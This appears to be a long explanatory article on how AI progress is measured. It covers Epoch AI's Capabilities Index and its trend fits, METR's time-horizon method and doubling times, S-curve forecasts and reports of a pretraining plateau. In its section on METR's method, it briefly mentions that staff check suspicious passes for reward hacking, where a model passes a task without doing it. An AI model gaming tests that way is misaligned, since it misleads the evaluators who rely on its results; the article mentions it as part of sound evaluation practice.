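Heron scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. It scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × 20)) is 0.88. Finch is level with the easy test, so it is 20 points below Heron. Osprey scored 73% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points above both that test and Heron. Osprey is therefore 30 points above Finch. The formula predicts that Osprey would score 95% on the easy test and Finch 12% on the hard one.

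This comparison depends entirely on Heron. If its developer had trained it specially for the hard test, and it would otherwise have scored 27%, then the hard test would be 10 points harder than it looks and Osprey would be 40 points better than Finch. Training one model for a test can therefore make a later model without such training look worse than it is. The real index is less fragile because many models link its benchmarks, as Heron does here. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out any model with three scores or fewer.

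Real tests also differ in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement could therefore look like a modest gain or a breakthrough, depending on the benchmark.

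The fit determines only relative positions. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to set the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 arbitrarily. In the paper's original units, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and one of those units equals about 24 of today's points. A score of 150 has no meaning by itself, and although GPT-5's 150 is 19% higher than GPT-4's 126, this does not mean that GPT-5 is 19% better.

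Giving each model a single number is a simplification, but it fits the benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation between models on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If a company concentrates on a few skills, its models can therefore score slightly higher or lower on the index depending on which tests are included.

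Epoch AI also bases the index on each model's highest score on each benchmark, regardless of reasoning effort, according to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent refit that estimates four abilities per model instead of one. The refit treats each effort setting as a separate model. Using the highest score is reasonable for tracking what is possible, but a rise in the index may partly reflect models that reason for longer and cost more to run.

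The larger weakness is the assumption that a point means the same thing across the whole scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. In the invented case, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95% would each count as ten points, and the formula applies the same rule to every test after adjusting for slope. Nobody has shown that chess puzzles, science questions and software repairs all follow the same curve. A somewhat different curve could fit the scores about as well and would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others. This assumption alone could produce a small bend in the trend, but it is harder, though not impossible, to explain a doubling of the pace this way.

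### Why the edition matters

Quoted scores should include the edition, because periodic refits change them. In the edition used for its December 2025 trend study, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026 the scores were 153.1 and 153.3, putting GPT-5.2 ahead. Both models were new in December, and their scores then were based on few results.

The set of benchmarks also changes. The paper used 38, Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41, and the total has since passed 50. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven were added in July 2026 alone. The fitting method has changed too, from ordinary least squares in the paper to a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for every score.

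Shifts of about a point rarely matter in a two-year trend, but they can easily decide which of two recent models is ahead. Other indices have the same problem, often worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. That version of the index had ten tests. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September, so a model that scores 65 on a later version is not necessarily as capable as Fable 5.

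### Choosing the window

In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, GPT-4 scored 126.2, GPT-4o 128.8, GPT-4.5 137.6 and GPT-5 150.0. The annual rate of progress depends heavily on which two models one compares.

| From | To | Gain in points | Time in years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.6 | 1.17 | 2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 8.8 | 0.79 | 11 |
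| GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 21.2 | 1.24 | 17 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 23.8 | 2.40 | 10 |

All of these rates are correct, but GPT-4o is a poor starting or ending point for a trend. It came at the end of a flat stretch, so a trend that ends with it looks slow and one that starts with it looks fast.

The plateau in combined benchmark scores was real but short. A forecast in the spring of 2024 that it would continue would have been badly wrong by September, when o1-mini came out.

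The central estimates make the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-4o look more certain than it is. The 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o, so the two largely overlap. If the true scores were 121 for GPT-4 and 129 for GPT-4o, the pace was about seven points a year, which is slow by later standards but not a standstill. Epoch AI also scores the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at only 121.9, four points below the March version. OpenAI may have made the model slightly worse in three months, but much of the drop is probably due to noise and to the two versions having taken different tests. Measured from the June version, GPT-4o gained about seven and a half points a year.

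The fast pace from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is much better established. GPT-5's score is fixed, so it has no interval, and the pace stays between 16 and 21 points a year whichever end of GPT-4o's interval is used.

### The bend in April 2024

Fitting a line to many models is a better way to measure the pace of progress than comparing two, since any two will give some rate. Epoch AI did this in December 2025 and found that the pace had risen from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. It extended the index back to December 2021, which brought the total to 149 models, and kept the 17 that had set a new record on release. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a single date. It tested 5,000 possible dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest total squared error.

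A bent line will always fit the data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, measures that add a penalty for each extra parameter. The bent line scored better on both. To see how much this result depended on a few models, Epoch AI drew 2,000 new samples from the 17 records, allowing repeats, and repeated the comparison on each. The bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The 90% confidence interval for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

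This is decent evidence, but 17 points are not many, and methods like this one raise false alarms. Ho and colleagues had earlier fitted a similar bend in the same month, with the pace rising 1.95-fold, but their result is not independent support because both studies use largely the same scores. When they tested their detector on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it still found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. The penalties in the December study should reduce the number of false alarms, though it is unclear by how much.

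Progress since then is more persuasive than either test. GPT-4 Turbo held the record in April 2024 with 127.6 points. If the old pace of 8.3 points a year had continued, the best model of November 2026 would have scored about 149, a little below GPT-5. But GPT-5 is clearly no longer competitive with the models of late 2026.

The date of the bend is less certain. Epoch AI links the bend to reasoning models, but its 90% interval for the date ends on 19 August 2024, and OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models until 12 September. The mismatch may come from the method, which allows bends but no jumps. If scores jumped in September, the fitted line would have to start rising faster before then to reach the higher level. Another possibility is that non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster. The scores from before 2023 are also uncertain. Epoch AI placed GPT-3.5 at 118.6, with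 an interval from 104 to 122, though the study's conclusions did not change much when Epoch AI left the early models out.

### Eight curves and four measures

The December study considered only straight lines, with or without a bend, so it could not tell a sudden change of pace from a gradual one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

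The researchers ranked these curves by how well they predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. They fitted each curve to the early part of the record, compared its predictions with later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Their main measure was the error over the following six months. Predicting later scores is a much harder test than fitting past ones, because a flexible curve can match every past fluctuation and still be far off on the next model.

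They also ran the analysis on four versions of the data, in case their choice of models had created the result. One version used only record-setting models. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including those that set no record. The other two turned the records into daily scores, one of them by drawing a straight line between each record and the next, so that a company could not appear to speed up progress merely by releasing models more often. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

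Epoch AI applied this analysis to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a newer version of WeirdML. Progress had sped up on all of them except the WeirdML V2 index. On those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

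Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, however. The researchers tested each top-ranked curve by dropping observations one at a time, or a tenth of the daily data at once. After these removals, another curve could often take first place, so they declined to name a precise growth rate. The pace may therefore have changed once and then held steady, or it may have been increasing all along. The difference is slight over two years of data but would be enormous over the next five. The researchers also drew the line between reasoning and other models after they knew how important reasoning had become, which a forecaster in early 2024 could not have done.

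Three of the four measures show a speed-up, but those three have a lot in common. The mathematics index shares tests with the ECI, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. Epoch AI points out that the speed-up is concentrated in mathematics and programming, which laboratories have deliberately targeted and where a machine can check the answers. The ability to write, negotiate or run a project could have kept improving at the old pace without these measures showing it.

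A single straight line fits the scores on WeirdML V2, which is also a programming test. This is evidence against a general acceleration, but it does not support a slowdown, since a straight line is consistent with a constant rate of improvement. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If that is right, the acceleration may be narrow even within programming. But the index has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

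A related objection is that people build benchmarks around the models of the day. A test that every current model fails, or that every model passes, is of little use, so designers aim for tasks that the next models might just manage. When the leading models are good at step-by-step reasoning, many new tests will require it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. As reasoning tests accumulate, the index measures something closer to reasoning ability, and models trained to reason gain points faster than they gain general usefulness. The method also uses one average score per benchmark, so splitting a test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

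The formula corrects for part of this. A new test that separates models sharply will get a steep slope, so a large jump in its score counts for fewer points. But the correction still assumes that every test follows one curve. It also doesn't help if models have become much better at one kind of task and little better at others, because a single number blends the two.

The clean solution would be to give every model from 2023 to 2026 the same broad set of tests, but saturation makes that nearly impossible. A fair reading is that improvement certainly sped up on the things the tests measure, and that the speedup in AI ability as a whole is uncertain in size and probably smaller.

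The usual tests barely measure some abilities. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, in which a model plays the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and has to learn from its mistakes. So far the models have shown little sign of doing so. One new test cannot establish a trend, but this one illustrates how the index can rise by 30 points while a skill that people use every day hardly improves.

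### A new method or a faster pace

The September 2026 rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models come from two separate lines. Epoch AI fitted the reasoning line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the non-reasoning line to the ten models that led their own group from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6. That gap of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

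Sceptics could cite that gap to argue that reasoning was perhaps a single invention that companies took two or three years to exploit fully. If so, the steeper trend reflects the spread of one idea and should flatten as the gains from it run out.

The gains did not shrink over the two years, as they should have if they were already running out. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Starting from o1 instead of o1-mini lowers the first figure to about 11.5, which would mean the gains sped up. Two years of steady gains rule out a short burst but not a longer one, because a line fitted to past scores doesn't show how much further the method can raise them. How fast companies can keep increasing the computation behind the method is much better evidence of that than the shape of the curve.

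Reasoning training may also explain less of the acceleration than the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models suggests. Non-reasoning models gained an average of 6 points a year, but their rate rose from about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to 11 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Progress therefore sped up among models without reasoning training as well, which fits the early date of the acceleration in the December study. The size of this change is uncertain because the interval around GPT-4o is wide, and GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. But Epoch AI also cautions that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering, and that the division between reasoning and other models is not entirely clean.

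The newest scores are above the trend line. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other readings from late 2026 give 173 as the best score, but refits often change scores by at least that much. The September line, extended to the week of Fable 5.2's release, reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was thus about five months ahead of the line, and its score was at the top of the range Epoch AI would have expected for the next record.

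On its own, a score at the edge of a 90% interval is not very surprising. About one model in twenty should score that high even if nothing has changed, and those models get the most attention. New models' scores are also uncertain, because most older tests are too easy for them and the harder tests have few results. Claude Fable 5's interval in September was over six points wide, nearly twice as wide as GPT-5.2's. However, Epoch AI reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Luck is a less likely explanation when two companies' models score this high in the same month, although a flaw in the tests could inflate both scores.

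Changes over a few months are a poor guide to the trend, as the scores from summer 2026 show. In the September table, no model released after Claude Fable 5 on 9 June had beaten its 162.5 points, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, came close. By 1 September the best score was nearly three points below the trend line, which might have suggested a slowdown. But from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 the best score rose at about 27 points a year, a rate that would suggest a sharp acceleration if measured alone. Over the fifteen months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the best score rose at about 19 points a year. That is faster than 14 points a year, but the figure depends heavily on the last few months.

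The September trend line would not reach 174 until April 2027. If no model has clearly beaten Fable 5.2 by then, November's scores will look like gains that the old trend predicted but that came early. If the record has risen by several more points, it will be hard to defend the estimate of a steady 14 points a year.

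## Trends in the length of task a model can finish

Much of the appeal of METR's time horizon is that most people can picture a job that takes a skilled programmer two hours, while a score of 174 on the ECI means nothing to someone who doesn't follow the index. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people, funded mainly by private philanthropies. It accepts free computing credits from the large AI companies, but no money.

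### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in March 2025. It measures length because models often seem to have the skills for each step but to struggle with stringing many together, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

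The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and see the results. A program marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR now makes six attempts per task, and its staff check suspicious passes for reward hacking, in which a model passes without doing the task.

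The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

This is the logistic curve that the ECI uses, except that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, instead of estimating it from the models' scores. Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope.

Suppose METR ran an invented model, Wren, 100 times at each of five task lengths.

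| Human time | Successes in 100 runs | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 83 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 61 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 52 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 34 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 20% |

A computer searches for the values of h and β that make these results most likely, and finds h = 60 minutes and β = 1. With β at 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, from 4 to 1 at 15 minutes to 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and 1 to 1 at an hour. Wren's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

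A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person an hour, not to how long Wren can work alone. Wren may finish such a task in ten minutes, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The series and its doubling times

The horizons in this table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The release date for GPT-3.5 is for the version OpenAI gave to developers before it released ChatGPT.

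| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 |

METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances upward represent equal multiples. A horizon that starts at h₀ and doubles every D months is h₀ × 2^(m/D) after m months. Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ h₀ + m/D, a straight line with a slope of 1/D, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and faster doubling as a steeper one. If doubling slowed, the line would bend towards the horizontal.

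Such a bend could appear even while task lengths were growing by more hours than ever. If the doubling time had lengthened from four months to eight when Opus 4.6 came out, the next eight months would still have added 12 hours, as much as all the progress up to that point. Conversely, a model series that gained exactly one hour every month would look impressive on a chart with a linear scale, even though its doubling time would keep growing.

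Estimates of the doubling time for the length of task a model can finish have fallen repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), puts it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. These estimates correspond to growth of between a little over threefold and tenfold a year.

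Estimates for single years are uncertain. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days, while Greenblatt estimated 185 days from much the same models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and early 2025 because it rested on seven models. But later results favour the faster estimates. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it would have reached about seven hours if it had doubled every seven months, or 32 hours if it had doubled every four. In its November report, METR gave horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks.

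Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month. Their central estimate was mid-2029, though they thought 2027 likely if the faster recent trend continued. A horizon of 27 hours that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours around September 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and the same calculation made in 2024, using the trend at the time, would have been wrong by years.

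### When the tasks run out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose a successor to Wren passes 80% of the four-hour tasks and METR has nothing longer. The curve then crosses 50% beyond the data, at a point that depends on β. The horizon is eight hours if β is 2, 16 hours if β is 1, and 64 hours if β is 0.5. Shorter tasks would normally help to estimate β, but if the model passes nearly all of them, there are few failures to fit.

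Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Most of the tasks took people eight hours or less, which is why METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses the need for longer ones. The upper end of the interval is five and a half times the estimate, while the estimate is less than two and a half times the lower end. The interval is lopsided because the tasks can still show that a model is at least fairly good but can no longer limit how good it might be. At recent rates, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

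In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a task length of roughly 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes this as the upper edge of METR's range. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so a flat stretch after May would have been very weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

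The November report deals with this by adding much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on their coding and optimisation tasks. The new figures should not simply be joined to the old series, because the two are based on different tasks. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, a severe slowdown, but METR's own estimate is less than half that.

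### The gap between 50% and 80%

A tool that fails half the time is not much use for work that nobody checks, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. In the original study, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly eleven times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

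Some gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is unavoidable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. This is the 100-step example with minutes in place of steps. In this model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is about 0.32.

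The real gap is wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a user gives such a model a two-hour job, it will often either succeed consistently at that sort of job or fail consistently, and it is hard to know which in advance.

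The choice of threshold can decide whether progress seems to have stopped. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum notes, relays METR figures that gave GPT-5 an original 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Someone who cared about reliability could reasonably have argued that autumn that little had changed.

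Over the longer run, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. The stall in late 2025 may also have been partly noise, because a few unexpected failures on short tasks can greatly change the estimated 80% horizon. METR expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability but has not measured it. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken ones could ruin the estimate.

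### Tidy tasks

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are not much like ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people share the chart as though it showed that AI is about to replace a large share of knowledge workers, when it measures software tasks. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. These features also suit reinforcement learning, so horizons could easily grow faster on METR's tasks than on ordinary work.

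METR acknowledges that the professionals it times are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. When Kwa and colleagues used real repairs to METR's own software as tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An eight-hour horizon might therefore correspond to an hour or less of work by someone who knows the code well.

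This affects how long the horizon is, but whether progress is slowing depends on how fast it grows. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the set. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the starting levels were very different and much of the data was less robust.

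These replies are valid but limited. Even the messier half of the original tasks was marked automatically, so the comparison could not cover the kind of work that critics have in mind. METR also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program marks it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the related complaint that horizons on AI companies' internal work are far shorter than the chart implies.

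The November report includes more open-ended tasks, with mixed results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, and the staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. But a low score at one date does not show a trend, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Nobody yet has a long enough series of results to tell whether models are improving about as fast on these tasks as on easily scored ones.

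### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Even within software, how long a task takes a person may not be a good guide to how hard it is for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that models struggle with some spatial problems that people solve quickly, but quickly do some things that would take a person an extremely long time. Marcus's complaint that GPT-5 broke the rules of chess supports the same point, since a person can learn those rules in an afternoon.

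METR agrees that abilities are uneven and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also defends its definition of a long task. A typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

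Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the measure more directly. They used results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for the models, then compared that with how long it took people. METR's formula assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The paper found something close to that over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

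GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and o1's was about 40, so most of the growth between them came in the range where longer tasks are not much harder. Even so, growth in this period was the slowest in the table above. Later gains came in the range where longer tasks are harder. Correcting for this difference reduces the measured progress in 2023 and 2024 but not the rapid growth since then, which strengthens the case that progress sped up.

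Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every time is too long by the same factor, all the horizons shift up together and the slope of the line stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

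An error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of only about 70 days. The human times for that benchmark were estimates, and the estimators had underestimated how long the easiest repairs take. This made weak models' horizons look too short and the growth since then look too fast. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have given the hardest tasks in its own data to its strongest people. If it did, the longest tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have been growing even faster than METR thinks. The new suite may be more exposed to such errors, because its longest tasks rely on estimates of how long a person would need.

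### Forecasts of an S-curve

Growth that looks exponential may be the first part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The fitted curve had already passed its midpoint, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025. They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible.

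Recent models have nearly all the influence on the fit because it minimises squared errors in minutes. A 10% error on GPT-5's original 137 minutes adds about six times as much to the total squared error as predicting zero for GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. METR rejects S-curves for a related reason. The early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

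The simple S-curve was wrong, because later models exceeded its ceiling. This kind of curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, which was June 2025. The best horizons on either side of that date were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. METR had estimated Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes seven weeks before the preprint's date of 9 February 2026, and it added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, eleven days after that date. METR's revised tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by about half, and raising the ceiling to match would put it at around five hours. That is at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and less than a third of the estimate for Mythos Preview.

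Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for base models' ability and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each part levels off, and finally stops growing. On this view, the straight line on METR's chart has depended on a new method arriving whenever an old one stopped producing gains, and nothing guarantees that another will arrive. They put the midpoint of the base-model curve at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026.

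If that is right, the horizon should never grow to much more than double its June 2026 level. At METR's latest rate, it would have doubled by late September. The November estimate therefore doesn't support the model, but it isn't enough to refute it, because it also covers months before June and METR changed the tasks between June and November.

Other forecasters also expected a slower pace. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would drop below tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so cheaply. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so this had not happened by November. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher concluded that the software forecasts she had made on 14 January were already much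 too conservative a month later. The predicted slowdown could still happen by the end of 2027, and there is a good reason to expect it.

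## Whether pretraining stalled between 2023 and 2025

Once reinforcement learning becomes expensive to scale up, further gains will depend more on pretraining, which many people had given up on by early 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". At the time, governments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were preparing rules on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs.

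### How error falls as compute grows

That assumption came from a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in work for OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that their error on unseen text, the log-perplexity, fell as a power of the training compute:

error = k × C^(−0.05)

Here C is the compute and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which cuts the remaining error by about 11%. The pattern was so regular that a developer could use small experiments to predict the error of a far larger model.

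Taken literally, the formula implies that enough compute would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, which can't be true of real text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and fitted a curve with a floor above zero. The power law then applies only to the reducible error, the part above the floor.

They also found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. The 2020 results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. Their model, Chinchilla, beat a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same compute, because they trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text.

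Suppose a model has an error of 1.000, of which 0.600 is the floor, and the exponent is 0.05.

| Compute | Reducible error | Total error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.957 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.918 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.283 | 0.883 | 0.035 |

The scaling law holds perfectly in this table, yet each row uses ten times the compute of the one before and brings a smaller gain. At this rate, halving the reducible error would take about a million times the compute. People who said in 2024 that the scaling laws still held and people who said that returns were diminishing could therefore have been describing the same curve.

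How much extra compute helps depends heavily on the exponent. The fit by Hoffmann and colleagues implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible part of the error, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it and a 90-fold increase halves it. Neither group found a rule for converting error into ability, so a model could reach its predicted error exactly and still be less capable than the company hoped.

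### The reports of November 2024

The Information reported on 9 November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training. But employees who had tried it told the publication that the final improvement was far smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some researchers thought Orion was better with language but not reliably better at tasks such as coding.

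Two days later Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at several laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His opinion carried weight because he had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling.

On 13 November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's Orion did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training, that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. Opus beat the previous version in tests, but by less than Anthropic expected for a model of its size and cost. The next day, Sam Altman posted "there is no wall".

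These reports relied largely on anonymous sources, who may have had their own motives for talking, and nobody outside the companies could test the models they described. But three news organisations with different sources reported much the same thing.

### Why the larger models might have disappointed

Scarce data was the most popular explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule calls for ten times as much text when compute increases a hundredfold, but the internet contains a limited amount. Sutskever made this point in a talk that December, when he compared training data to fossil fuel. Epoch AI had estimated that developers would not exhaust the stock of public human writing until some time between 2026 and 2032, but good material on difficult subjects could have become scarce much earlier.

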